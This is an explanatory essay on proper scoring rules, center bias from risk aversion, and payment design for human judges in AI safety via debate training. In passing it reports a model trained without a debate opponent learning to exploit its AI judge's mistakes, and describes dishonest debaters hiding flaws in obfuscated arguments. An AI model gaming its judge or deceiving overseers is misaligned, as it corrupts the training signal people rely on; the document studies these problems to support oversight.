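# Proper scoring rules and incentives for honest human probability reports

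## Why debate training needs honest probabilities from paid judges

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a person according to the probability they stated for a claim and whether the claim turned out to be true. Under a typical rule, if it rains, someone who gave rain a 90 percent chance earns more than someone who gave it 60 percent, and if it stays dry, they earn less. A rule is *proper* if stating their honest probability maximizes a person's expected payment, whatever they believe. The most obvious rule, which pays in proportion to the probability a person placed on the correct answer, is not proper.

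One possible use for such rules is AI safety via debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge whose response sets their rewards. If the judge is a paid person who reports a probability, how the judge earns money affects what the AI systems learn.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a limit on ordinary training. People can teach an AI system by judging its answers, but some answers are too complicated for anyone to judge unaided. Their remedy was to give the judge a second AI system with a motive to find fault with the first. The simplest version has five steps:

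1. Two debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer (they may agree).
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both towards whatever wins.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now choose sensibly. The debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters are good at foreseeing objections, the line they chose is evidence about the rest. This all depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test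 in each setting.

Debate has made human judges more accurate in two experiments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human debaters argue over short stories that the judges had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time, against 74 percent when they heard from a single expert who defended the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used AI debaters and unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Many judges were still wrong, so a judge who has just read a debate has good reason to be unsure.

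Training needs far more judgments than people can supply. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human response and having that model judge most debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller AI model as the only judge while training a larger one on mathematics problems. The debate-trained model reached about 75 percent accuracy and stayed there. A model trained without an opponent reached about 73 percent and then declined, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

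Human reports still matter where a model stands in for people, because a model that imitates people will also imitate their errors. In its sketch of a safety argument for debate, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that random errors by judges should average out during training but systematic errors will not. A payment scheme that gives every judge a reason to shade their answers in the same direction produces systematic errors.

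### Why arguments come in pieces

Real arguments are often too long to judge whole. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that submits a large change to some software. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater traces the function step by step, the opponent challenges one step that relies on a code library, and the dispute narrows to which version of the library the live system runs. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code. Each narrower claim that the larger one depends on is called a subclaim.

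Splitting an argument into subclaims also gives a dishonest debater a way to hide a flaw. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The opponent can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, so one of these subclaims must be false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, and both debaters may be unable to do that. Arguments like this, which everyone knows contain a flaw that nobody can locate, are called obfuscated arguments.

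In response, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which one AI system, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover can then gain only by identifying a probability that is too high or too low. A human judges only the last step, when the debate has reached something a person can assess. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* describes the protocol as untested in practice and asks for trials with human participants.

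### Why ask for a probability

A yes-or-no answer discards information, and the loss grows with the number of subclaims. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten independent subclaims, and the judge thinks each is 95 percent likely to be true. A judge who can only answer yes or no will say yes to all ten, and the conclusion will look secure. But by the judge's own estimates, the conclusion is only about 60 percent likely (0.95^10). Irving and colleagues saw a related difficulty in arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. They proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They also warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

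Probabilities also let the reward vary with the strength of the case. With verdicts alone, a judge who is 55 percent convinced gives the same reward as one who is certain. This is harmful when the answer is wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. Kenton and colleagues obtained a graded reward from their AI judge by running it eight times on each debate and using the share of votes, so a six-to-two split gave the debaters 0.75 and 0.25. A person can't give eight fresh answers to the same debate, but can state a probability instead. Michael and colleagues had their judges enter figures such as 70 percent for one answer and 30 for the other, and the debaters' scores depended on the final figures.

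Trainers could also use confidence to decide which judgments to trust. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that judges rated at 75 or more out of 100 for confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 percent. Their scale started at "not at all confident", so it was not quite a probability; a person with no idea which of two answers is right should give each 50 percent. UK AISI's agenda raises the similar idea of giving more weight to training signals that raters feel surer about. Neither idea works if judges learn that they earn more by sounding certain, because their confidence reports will then vary too little to be useful for sorting judgments.

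### What can go wrong with a stated probability

Suppose a judge assigns a 95 percent probability to a claim that is false. This may be bad luck, since one in twenty claims given that probability should be false. If it keeps happening, there are three other possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

The judge may lack information. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge sided with the lying debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it was never corrected. A better format might have prevented this (Irving and Askell later let the judge ask questions), but a better payment formula would not have given the judge the missing information.

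The judge may have the information and still form a belief that is stronger or weaker than the evidence warrants. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 paid judges debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a device such as professional jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The judges earned a $0.50 bonus for naming the culprit, so they had no financial reason to choose a suspect they thought innocent. The rhetoric probably changed what they believed.

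A judge may also report a probability that differs from what they believe, such as 95 percent when they believe 70 percent. The payment might make exaggeration profitable, or the judge might want to look decisive. Proper scoring rules are meant to close this gap between belief and report. Payment may also persuade people to read more carefully and so improve their beliefs, but that is a separate effect, and a rule can achieve either one without the other.

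Researchers see only the probability a judge reports, so it is hard to tell whether an inaccurate report reflects an inaccurate belief or misstates an accurate one. Michael and colleagues found their judges fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Those judges may have been too sure, or they may have reported higher probabilities than they believed, and their recorded answers are consistent with both explanations.

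### The basic terms

An example with one judge and one claim is enough to define the terms. The claim is that the live system runs a different library version from the one in the documentation.

The *belief*, p, is the probability the judge actually holds, say 0.7. The *report*, q, is the probability the judge states, which might be 0.9. The *outcome* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so it is 1 if the versions do differ. Paying judges by outcome requires knowing the outcome, which is difficult in debate. Irving and Askell observe that debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, since anyone with such a source would train on it directly. Experimenters get around this by using questions whose answers they know and the judge does not.

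*Expected value* is the average of the possible payments, each weighted by its probability. For this judge, a ticket that pays $10 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $0 = $7. *Risk neutrality* means caring only about expected value, so a risk-neutral judge would sell the ticket for $7.01 but not for $6.99. *Risk aversion* means being willing to accept a lower expected value in exchange for less risk. A judge who would rather have $6 for certain than keep the ticket is risk-averse.

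*Calibration* describes a long run of reports. If a judge says 70 percent about 100 different claims and about 70 of them are true, the judge is well calibrated at that level. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question, in a set where half the claims are true, is perfectly calibrated but gives the trainer no information about which claims are true.

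### A payment that rewards exaggeration

Now suppose the trainer offers $10 multiplied by the probability the judge placed on the right answer. A judge who reports 70 percent gets $7 if the claim is true and $3 if it is false. The scheme looks fair, and it does pay more to people who lean the right way. Here is what it offers a judge whose belief is 70 percent:

| Report | Pay if the claim is true | Pay if the claim is false | Expected pay |
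|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 70% | $7.00 | $3.00 | $5.80 |
| 90% | $9.00 | $1.00 | $6.60 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

Honesty costs this judge $1.20 on average. In general the expected pay in dollars is

10 × [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 10 × [(1 − p) + (2p − 1)q].

The report q appears only in the last term, so expected pay changes at a constant rate as q rises. If the judge's belief p is above one half, 2p − 1 is positive and the best report is 100 percent; if p is below one half, the best report is zero. A risk-neutral judge who is 51 percent sure will therefore report 100 percent, just like one who is 99 percent sure. The trainer then learns only which side the judge favors, and a debater who barely persuaded the judge gets the same reward as one who proved the case conclusively.

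Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Reporting 50 percent guarantees $5 whatever the truth, so a sufficiently cautious judge will move their report from 100 percent towards 50. The same payment formula can therefore lead one person to exaggerate and another with the same belief to report too cautiously.

Proper rules, of which the quadratic and logarithmic are the best known, remove the reward for exaggeration by penalizing confident errors disproportionately. However, the usual proof that they work assumes a risk-neutral judge, who cares only about the average payoff. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that such a rule need not be proper for a judge who also dislikes the risk that comes with the truthful report.

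The practical question is which payment schemes would get honest probabilities from paid judges whose estimates set the rewards of AI debaters in training. Theory can give the best report under a given scheme for a person with a given attitude to risk, and laboratory experiments can test whether people actually report that way. The experimenter can set the true probability, for instance by telling participants that 70 of the 100 balls in a bag are red, and then compare it with what they report. Debate studies are closest to the intended use, but few were designed to test payment. Michael and colleagues, for example, scored their judges with a logarithmic rule and ranked them on a leaderboard, but paid them by the hour regardless of their scores.

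## How quadratic and logarithmic payments reward the true belief

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before anyone paid people to judge debates. Around 1905, W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia. An American colleague, E. B. Garriott, objected that the public insisted on plain statements. Border recounts the dispute in the 2019 lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*. Once forecasters stated probabilities, someone had to grade them, and a badly chosen grading rule could lead them to report probabilities they didn't believe.

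*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score that became the quadratic rule. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wrote that forecasters may start "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than to analyze the weather. His score squares the gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), adds the squares for all possible outcomes, and averages the totals over the forecasts. It ranges from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for the worst possible one. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.42.

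Writers usually credit Brier with the first strictly proper rule, under which the honest report scores better than every other report. Border finds Brier's argument for this hard to follow. Brier clearly stated a narrower result, that a forecaster who must give the same probability every time scores best by giving the actual frequency of rain. I. J. Good proved in 1952 that a logarithmic score is strictly proper.

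In a 1956 paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy described, without proof, the form that every strictly proper rule must take. His example was a buyer who pays a weatherman according to the stated probabilities and the weather that follows. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the paper for the case of two possible weathers, and admitted that he had never understood it. The two-outcome case matters for a judge because a claim is either true or false. The statistician L. J. Savage gave a general account of that case in 1971.

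### The quadratic rule

For a single claim, the usual quadratic rule pays

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true,
- 1 − q² if it is false.

This is 1 minus half of Brier's score, because Brier counted the same squared gap twice, once for rain and once for no rain. A judge who believes the claim with probability p and reports q has an expected score of

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²].

Since 1 − (1 − q)² equals 2q − q², multiplying out gives

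2pq − pq² + 1 − p − q² + pq² = 1 − p + 2pq − q².

The slope of this expression as q changes is 2p − 2q. It is positive while the report is below the belief, zero when q = p, and negative above that, so the honest report is the single best one. Completing the square gives the same result in a more useful form:

expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

The judge's report affects only the last term, which is the penalty for misreporting.

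The judge from the earlier example, who is 70 percent sure and has $10 at stake, now expects $7.90 from an honest report and $7.00 from a report of 100 percent. When the payment was proportional to the probability given to the right answer, the judge expected $5.80 from the honest report and $7.00 from the report of 100 percent.

Suppose a judge is 70 percent sure that a claim is true. At a report of 50 percent, one more percentage point adds about 10 cents to the payment if the claim is true and subtracts about 10 cents if it is false, which is a good bet for this judge. At 70 percent, one more point adds about 6 cents or subtracts about 14, so the judge breaks even on average (0.7 × 6 = 0.3 × 14). At 90 percent, one more point adds 2 cents or subtracts 18, so the report is already too high.

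*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, turns this reasoning into a procedure. A price climbs from 0 to 1, and the judge buys a small bet on the claim at each price until they choose to stop. The price at which they stop is their report. A judge who stops before the price reaches their belief misses bets they would expect to make money on, and one who continues past that point buys bets they expect to lose money on. The payments match the quadratic rule, apart from a sum that does not depend on the report.

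### The logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope as q changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). Setting the slope to zero gives p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, and so q = p. The slope falls steadily as q rises, so this is the maximum.

Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so a trainer who pays judges with the logarithmic rule has to add a constant. Adding a constant to a proper rule, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves it proper. The constant can differ between the two outcomes, because the judge's report doesn't affect it.

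*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) suggests comparing the rules fairly by giving them the same payment for a correct report of 100 percent and the same payment for an even split. Ten dollars times the quadratic rule pays $10 for the first and $7.50 for the second. The matching logarithmic rule starts from the same $10 and subtracts $2.50 for every halving of the probability placed on the true outcome. A judge who gave that outcome 50 percent therefore earns $7.50, 25 percent earns $5, 6.25 percent earns nothing, and below that the judge owes money.

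Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so this scheme in effect pays $2.50 per bit. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes the multiplier in the logarithmic rule as a price for information.

The table shows both schemes for a judge whose belief is 70 percent.

| Report | Quadratic: true | Quadratic: false | Quadratic: expected | Logarithmic: true | Logarithmic: false | Logarithmic: expected |
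|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 | $8.71 | $5.66 | $7.80 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 | $9.62 | $1.70 | $7.24 |
| 99% | $10.00 | $0.20 | $7.06 | $9.96 | −$6.61 | $4.99 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 | $10.00 | unlimited loss | unlimited loss |

Up to about 90 percent the two schemes are hard to tell apart. Beyond that they diverge quickly.

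### What all proper rules have in common

Savage's result is easiest to see by treating a scoring rule as a menu of bets. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), start with two bets, one paying $100 if the claim is true and the other paying $100 if it is false. A judge's choice reveals only whether their belief is above or below 50 percent. Adding a third option that pays $75 whatever happens sorts risk-neutral judges into three groups, because those with beliefs between 25 and 75 percent take the sure money. More options sort judges more finely, and with a continuous range of options the choice can reveal the exact belief.

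A report of q is a choice from such a menu. It selects the bet that pays S(q,1) if the claim is true and S(q,0) if it is false. For a judge with belief p, that bet is worth

p × S(q,1) + (1 − p) × S(q,0),

which is a straight line when plotted against p. Each possible report has its own line, and the judge wants the line that is highest at their own belief. The upper edge of all these lines is a curve, G(p), which shows the most that a judge with each belief can expect to earn. The highest of many straight lines always forms a convex curve, one that bends upwards like a bowl.

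Under a proper rule, the line for report q must touch the curve at the point where the belief is also q. So a rule is proper exactly when its lines are tangents to a convex curve. Written out, the payments are

S(q,1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q,0) = G(q) − qG′(q),

where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, give the formula in this form.

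Under such a rule, a judge who believes the probability is p but reports q earns G(q) + (p − q)G′(q) on average, which is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this is at most G(p), the average payment for reporting p honestly. If the curve has no straight stretches, every dishonest report earns strictly less on average.

The quadratic rule comes from the curve G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), and the logarithmic rule from G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Any other bowl-shaped curve also yields a proper rule. The best known of these is the spherical rule, which divides the probability placed on the truth by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the reported probability. A payment proportional to the probability on the right answer fails because the lines for all reports cross at a belief of 50 percent, and their upper edge is a V formed only by the lines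 for reports of 0 and 100 percent.

Healy points out that properness fixes the ratio between what a judge gains from slightly raising a report if the claim is true and what the judge loses if it is false. At a report of q, that ratio is (1 − q) to q. At 95 percent, then, the judge must lose 19 times as much from an extra point if the claim is false as they gain if it is true. A designer can scale both amounts, but cannot change their ratio to make a proper rule seem less harsh to a confident judge.

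### What a misreport costs

A dishonest report lowers the judge's expected score by the vertical distance between the curve and the tangent they chose. For the quadratic rule, this distance is (p − q)², where p is the judge's belief and q is their report. A judge who believes 80 percent but reports 70 percent has an expected score of 0.83 instead of 0.84.

For the logarithmic rule the cost is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

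Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. For the judge who believes 80 percent and reports 70, it is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.107 − 0.081 = 0.026.

For a judge who believes 99 percent and reports 90, it is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.1) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071.

Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss from misreporting in that second case is 0.09², or 0.0081. The next table shows these losses on the matched $10 scales and adds a judge who believes 90 percent but reports 99.

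| Belief | Report | Quadratic: expected loss | Logarithmic: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 10 cents | 9 cents |
| 99% | 90% | 8 cents | 26 cents |
| 90% | 99% | 8 cents | 52 cents |

Under the quadratic rule, only the size of the gap between report and belief matters. A nine-point gap lowers the average payment by the same amount anywhere on the scale and in either direction. Under the logarithmic rule, a gap lowers the average payment more near 0 and 100 percent, and exaggeration lowers it more than caution. *Scoring Rules (2022)*, a LessWrong wiki entry, warns that forecasters may therefore be drawn to err on the side of caution. An honest report still earns the most on average, but a judge who is unsure of their own belief has more reason to fear exaggerating than being too cautious.

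Whether the ends of the scale should get this extra weight depends on how the trainer uses the reports. Suppose again that a conclusion rests on ten independent subclaims, but that the judge believes each at 99 percent, which makes the conclusion about 90 percent likely. If the judge reports 90 percent for each subclaim instead, the conclusion appears to be only 35 percent likely, and a debater who argued well loses most of the reward. Under the quadratic rule, the judge gives up only about 8 cents per subclaim by doing this, so in a long argument an error with a small penalty can reverse the result.

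### Why incentives are weak near the truth

Under either rule, the judge has little reason to be exact, because the expected payment barely changes when the report differs slightly from the true belief. Under the quadratic rule, halving the error cuts the expected loss to a quarter. A judge with $10 at stake under this rule who rounds every belief to the nearest 10 percent is off by at most 5 percentage points, for an expected loss of at most 2.5 cents per claim.

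Luck also makes the cost of shading a report hard to notice. A judge who believes 80 percent but reports 70 receives $9.10 instead of $9.60 when the claim is true, and $5.10 instead of $3.60 when it is false. Shading therefore loses 50 cents four times in five and gains $1.50 otherwise. Even if the judge recorded what both reports would have earned, they would need around 250 such claims before the 10-cent average advantage of honesty stood out clearly from chance. Judges are therefore unlikely to learn from experience that honesty pays best, so they have to understand why it does or take the trainer's word for it.

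This weakness matters because other motives may be stronger. A judge who enjoys looking decisive, or who finds it easier to type 50 percent, may be willing to give up 10 cents. If many judges share the motive, their reports will contain a systematic error.

Multiplying all the payments by ten multiplies the cost of a misreport by ten, but it also multiplies the trainer's budget and the judge's risk by ten. Changing the shape of the curve while keeping the same maximum payment can also increase the cost of a misreport, but only up to a limit. A small misreport costs about half the curvature of G, G″(p), times the squared error. Healy observes that if all payments lie between 0 and 1, every line on the graph has a slope between −1 and 1. The slope of the curve can therefore rise by at most 2 as the belief goes from 0 to 1, so the curvature added up over all beliefs is at most 2.

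A fixed payment range limits the total curvature a proper rule can have over the scale. The quadratic rule reaches that limit and spreads the curvature evenly, with a value of 2 everywhere. Any other proper rule with the same payment range must have a curvature below 2 somewhere, so its weakest incentive is weaker than the quadratic rule's. Schlag and colleagues also prove this result.

That is a good reason to choose it when the trainer has no idea what judges will believe. A trainer who expects most beliefs to fall in one part of the scale could do better by spending more of the budget there.

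### Capping the logarithmic rule

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty grows without limit as a judge's report on a false claim approaches 100 percent. No trainer can collect an unlimited debt, and few people would accept judging work on which they could lose money. Real payments therefore need a floor, but if the trainer simply caps the penalty, reporting the true belief no longer always earns the judge the highest expected payment.

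If the trainer in the $10 version above pays zero whenever the formula gives a negative amount, a judge should never report 95 percent. The formula reaches zero when the judge has put 6.25 percent on the truth, so a judge who reports 93.75 percent and is wrong already gets nothing. Going up to 100 percent adds no further penalty and still earns a little more if the claim is true.

The floor also distorts reports of less extreme beliefs. A judge who believes 90 percent expects $8.83 from reporting honestly and $9.00 from reporting 100 percent. The two options break even at a belief of about 84 percent, so a risk-neutral judge expects to earn more by reporting 100 percent above that point and, by symmetry, zero below about 16 percent. Beliefs across nearly a third of the scale are therefore reported as either zero or 100 percent, which hides the differences among them.

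Schlag and colleagues note that a truncated logarithmic rule is no longer strictly proper. How much this matters depends on how the rule is truncated. It is better to limit the reports than the payments, for instance by accepting only reports from 1 to 99 percent and setting the constants so that the lowest payment is zero. Judges with beliefs inside that range still do best by being honest. Judges who are more than 99 percent sure do best by reporting 99, so the trainer can't tell them apart, but no one gains by exaggerating.

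The capped logarithmic rule also has drawbacks. It penalizes small misreports more heavily than the quadratic rule only when the judge's belief is above about 88 percent or below about 12. With payments running from $0 to $10, a judge who reports 70 percent on a belief of 80 loses about 6 cents on average, compared with 10 under the quadratic rule. A judge who reports 90 percent on a belief of 99 loses about 16 cents, compared with 8. The capped rule also pays $8.51 to anyone who reports 50 percent, so a judge can secure most of the maximum payment whatever they believe.

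### Selten's case for the quadratic rule

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, approached the choice from another side. Instead of comparing incentives, the economist Reinhard Selten listed properties that a good rule should have and proved that only the quadratic rule, up to a change of scale, has all four:

1. Relabeling the possible answers does not change the scores.
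2. Adding an impossible answer, to which the judge gives zero probability, does not change the scores.
3. The cost of reporting q when the truth is p equals the cost of reporting p when the truth is q.
4. The honest report is the best one.

The logarithmic rule meets every condition except the third, which Selten called neutrality. Bickel notes that Savage had already shown that the quadratic rule is the only one with symmetric costs for a claim that can only be true or false.

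Selten wanted to compare how well rival theories predict experimental results. Neutrality is appealing there because a rule without it treats two theories differently depending on which is right. Selten also objected that the logarithmic rule is extremely sensitive to small errors about small probabilities, yet gives the same expected score to all errors in which someone reports zero for a possible event. A person who gives zero to an event with a one-in-a-million chance has the same expected score, minus infinity, as one who gives zero to a coin landing heads.

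The objection to reports of exactly zero is sound, but limiting the range of reports answers it. Neutrality is harder to justify for paid judges. In the example with ten subclaims, the trainer has good reason to care more about the gap between 90 and 99 percent than the gap between 50 and 59 percent. A rule that treats those gaps alike is simple to explain but does not reflect the trainer's potential losses.

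### Choosing between the two for paid judges

If a debate has three or more possible answers, the logarithmic rule has a further advantage. It is then the only proper rule whose score depends solely on the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose one judge gives three answers 50, 50 and 0 percent, and another gives them 48, 26 and 26. If the first answer is right, the first judge put more probability on the truth, but the quadratic rule gives the second judge the higher score, because it also penalizes concentrating the remaining probability on one wrong answer. Bickel expects students to find such results unfair, and paid judges might too. With only two answers the difference disappears, because the probability on one answer fixes the probability on the other. (Schlag and colleagues offer a proof that the logarithmic rule is unique even with two answers, but the quadratic rule defined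 above is a counterexample.)

The choice between the quadratic and logarithmic rules rarely changes who ranks highest. Students in a decision analysis course at Stanford University assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each exam question and received logarithmic scores. Bickel rescored the exams of 1,030 students with the quadratic rule, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.991. But the students had all answered with the logarithmic rule in mind, so the comparison can't show whether they would have reported the same probabilities under the quadratic rule.

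A trainer who only wants to rank judges or decide how much to trust each of them can use logarithmic scores without basing pay on them, as Michael and colleagues did. The budget then doesn't require a cap. The logarithmic rule also fits the standard method of updating trust in several experts, which, for each expert, multiplies together the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

When payment depends on the score, the quadratic rule is the better default for a single true-or-false claim. Its payments have a natural minimum and maximum, it is strictly proper over the whole scale, and its incentive to report honestly is not especially weak for any range of beliefs. It suits the final question of a debate, where judges who have heard both sides may hold almost any belief.

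Judges can often check the small subclaims at the end of a long argument directly, so most honest beliefs about them will be close to 0 or 100 percent, and small differences there decide whether the whole argument stands. For these subclaims, a logarithmic rule with reports limited to between 1 and 99 percent roughly doubles the expected payment a judge loses by reporting 90 percent when they believe 99, compared with a quadratic rule with the same maximum payment. Bickel also found that in many cases attitudes to risk affect reports less under the logarithmic rule. The trainer should set the limits to suit the length of the argument. If a conclusion rests on a hundred subclaims, a judge who is sure of every one and reports the maximum of 99 percent each time will still appear to give the conclusion only a 37 percent chance.

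## How risk aversion, payment size and hedging change the best report

Under the quadratic rule, a person who cares only about the average payment does best by reporting honestly. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives an example in which the person also dislikes risk. An analyst believes that a project has a 75 percent chance of success, and an investor pays for the forecast by the quadratic rule, with a maximum of 100. The honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25. A report of 50 percent pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75, and the investor will then learn nothing. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, treats the option of avoiding risk by reporting 50 percent as the central problem with the quadratic rule.

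The analyst can reduce risk without going all the way to 50 percent. A report of 63 percent pays 86.31 or 60.31. Compared with honesty, it gives up only 1.44 on average but cuts the gap between the two payments from 50 to 26. The average cost grows with the square of the misreport, while the gap shrinks in direct proportion to it. A small first step towards 50 percent therefore reduces risk at almost no average cost, and any risk-averse judge should take it.

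In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) proved that under any smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, not just the quadratic one, a risk-averse judge's best report lies between their belief and 50 percent. The more risk-averse the judge, the closer the best report is to 50 percent. This shift toward 50 percent is called center bias. Honest reporting is still best for a risk-averse judge only when their belief is 0, 50 or 100 percent.

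### The best report under exponential utility

To predict how far a judge will shade, we need a description of how much they dislike risk. Economists use a utility function, u(x), which gives the value a person places on receiving x dollars. For a risk-averse person the function flattens as x grows, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. The judge then chooses the report with the highest expected utility:

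p × u(payment if true) + (1 − p) × u(payment if false).

Suppose the trainer pays by the quadratic rule with a maximum of M dollars, so the two payments are M[1 − (1 − q)²] and M[1 − q²]. Raising the report slightly increases the first payment at a rate of 2M(1 − q) and reduces the second at a rate of 2Mq. At the best report, the gain and the loss balance:

p(1 − q) × u′(payment if true) = (1 − p)q × u′(payment if false),

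where u′ is the extra utility from one more dollar. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, show that the same condition applies to every smooth proper rule for a true-or-false claim. For a risk-neutral judge u′ is the same on both sides, and the condition reduces to q = p. A risk-averse judge who reports more than 50 percent will have more money if the claim is true, so an extra dollar is worth less to them in that case. They lower the report to move some money to the other case.

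Exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−ax), makes the condition easy to solve. The number a measures risk aversion, and it stays the same however rich the judge is. The payment if the claim is true exceeds the payment if it is false by M(2q − 1), so substituting u′ and taking logarithms gives

ln[q/(1 − q)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] − k(2q − 1), where k = aM.

The quantity ln[p/(1 − p)] is the log-odds of p. It is 0 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 80 percent and 4.60 at 99 percent. The report q appears on both sides of the equation, but trial and error solves it quickly. For a belief of 80 percent and k = 1, a report of 72 percent gives 0.94 on the left and 1.39 − 0.44 = 0.95 on the right, so the best report is about 72 percent.

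The next table gives the best reports for several beliefs. The second column expresses k, when M is $10, as the sure sum that the judge would accept in place of a coin toss for $10.

| k | Value of a coin toss for $10 | Belief 60% | Belief 80% | Belief 90% | Belief 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | $4.88 | 60% | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 | $3.80 | 57% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
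| 5 | $1.37 | 53% | 60% | 66% | 81% |

A single judge's reports still rise with their beliefs, so the trainer can tell which of two claims that judge finds more likely. Comparing reports from different judges is harder, because a report of 81 percent could come from a very risk-averse judge who is 99 percent sure or from a nearly risk-neutral one who is 82 percent sure. The debaters who persuaded these two judges would get the same reward.

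Center bias also compounds across the subclaims of an argument. If a judge believes each of ten independent subclaims at 99 percent, honest reports would imply 90 percent for the conclusion, but the best reports imply only 77 percent with k = 1 and 13 percent with k = 5. Adding more judges does not help, because risk aversion biases them all in the same direction.

Changing to the logarithmic rule helps only a little. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller found that under exponential utility, risk aversion divides the log-odds by 1 + ab, where b is the multiplier in the logarithmic rule. On the matched $10 scale used earlier, a judge who believes 80 percent would report 73 percent under the logarithmic rule and 72 under the quadratic when k = 1, or 62 and 60 when k = 5. At a belief of 99 percent and k = 1, the logarithmic rule does slightly worse, with a report of 96.7 percent against 97.5.

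With three or more answers, risk aversion brings the reported probabilities closer together without necessarily moving each one towards an equal share. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a risk-averse forecaster with a logarithmic payment believes three outcomes have probabilities of 30, 5 and 65 percent. The best report is about 35, 14 and 51 percent, which moves the first probability from below one third to above it.

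### Small payments distort less but motivate less

In the formula for k, risk aversion and the size of the payment appear only as a product. A judge with risk aversion a = 0.1 per dollar values a coin toss for $10 at $3.80. If this judge believes a claim is 80 percent likely, they report 79 percent when the maximum payment is $1, 72 percent when it is $10, and 60 percent when it is $50. Smaller payments bring the report closer to the belief because people are nearly risk-neutral about small amounts.

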